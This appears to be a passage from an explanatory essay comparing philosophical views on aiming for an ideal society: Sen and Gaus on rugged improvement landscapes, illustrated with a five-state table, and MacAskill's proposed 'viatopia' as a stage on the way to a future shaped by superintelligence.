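Their list of possible mistakes may also be better evidence that people disagree about what is good than that a good future is hard to achieve. A galaxy preserved as wilderness is a triumph on one moral view and a waste on another. No future can satisfy both, but the correct view, if there is one, might still be easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill need their second argument, about which views set a demanding standard, to rule this out.

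Nozick would reject their standard, because he judged utopias by what their inhabitants think, and the inhabitants of the common-sense utopia might consider it the best possible world. Bader adds that if we use an external standard, "utopia" becomes a label for whatever our theory of value favours. But an optimiser needs to know which theory of value is right, because contented people can be mistaken, for instance about whether their machines suffer.

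People can reach even a narrow target if they aim well. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open that moral views might converge on the truth, or that people with different views might trade and each get most of what they want. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the next essay in the series argues that humanity may well miss the target anyway.

### Climbing without knowing the summit

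Even if the best future is a narrow target, Sen's argument in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) implies that we can make progress without identifying it first. He argues that knowing what a perfect society would be like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two imperfect ones. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Denali without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing the best option is not enough either, because another option can resemble it without being good. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two less than either, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

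The American philosopher Gerald Gaus replied in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that Sen's approach works if improvement is like climbing a single smooth hill, where every step up leads nearer the top. But institutions affect how well other institutions work. Making it easy to dismiss workers might be good policy in a country with generous unemployment pay but cruel in one without it. So the landscape may be rugged, with many peaks separated by valleys.

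Suppose five possible states of society stand in a row, and each reform moves society to a neighbouring state.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

A reformer who starts at A and accepts only improvements will move to B and stop, because both of B's neighbours are worse. She will never reach E, which is worth nearly twice as much as B. D is next to the best state but is the worst of the five, like the mixture of wines.

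Suppose society spends one generation in each state it passes through. If it stays at B, the next three generations get 5 each. If it heads for E, they get 4, 2 and 9. Both totals are 15, but on the path to E every later generation gets 4 more than it would have at B. An optimiser that maximised total welfare over a long future would therefore head for E, while one that refused to leave any generation worse off would stay at B for ever.

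But reformers do not have this table. Gaus argued that we know much more about societies like our own than about very different ones. If E has an even chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected worth is 4.5, which is less than B's. People devoted to an ideal may therefore give up improvements they are fairly sure of for a society they may be wrong about, and this is the tyranny in Gaus's title. He also thought that an ideal gives little guidance if the landscape is too rugged, because we can then learn almost nothing about a state from its neighbours.

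Gaus's argument is less damaging to Sen than it may seem. Reformers can compare B with E without knowing that E is the best state. If there were a sixth state, F, worth 12, the reasons to prefer E to B would be the same. The example shows that reformers should also compare states that are not neighbours, and Sen's argument allows this. But knowing about F would matter if moving to E made F harder to reach.

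Having many communities, as Nozick proposed, is another way to explore a rugged landscape. If they try different institutions, one of them may find E, and others may be able to copy it without living at D for a generation. Nozick similarly argued to people who believe in one best society that trying many communities and abandoning the failures is a better way to find it than designing it in advance. Bader finds this plausible but notes that people may be too reluctant to experiment, in which case a state that paid for experiments might do better than a minimal one. Copying can also fail, because the institutions that are best for one community's circumstances may not suit another's.

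### Aiming for a stage on the way

MacAskill has since proposed that people aim for a good intermediate stage instead of a final society. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, he calls this stage "viatopia", meaning a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He has in mind the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field.

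MacAskill rejects the pursuit of a fixed ideal because earlier generations were confident about perfect societies that now look terrible. But he thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended, would not be enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once. For example, people would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and first become wiser and better at cooperating. He thinks they can't make that choice without some idea of where society should be going.

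MacAskill suggests looking for things that would be useful whatever people later decided to aim for. The philosopher John Rawls had applied this idea to individuals, who have reason to want health and freedom of thought whatever else they want. For a whole society, MacAskill's provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants people to keep many futures possible, reflect on their values and debate in ways that help better arguments win. In the row of states, this would mean judging B partly by which states people could reach from it.

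People with different values may not accept this list. Someone who thinks wealth corrupts people would not agree that it is useful whatever one's aims. The items can also conflict. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible but also to make viatopia's institutions hard to overturn, which leaves fewer futures open to people who come to think those institutions are wrong. Waiting can also harm people, since those who die of a disease while others reflect will not benefit from a wiser decision later.
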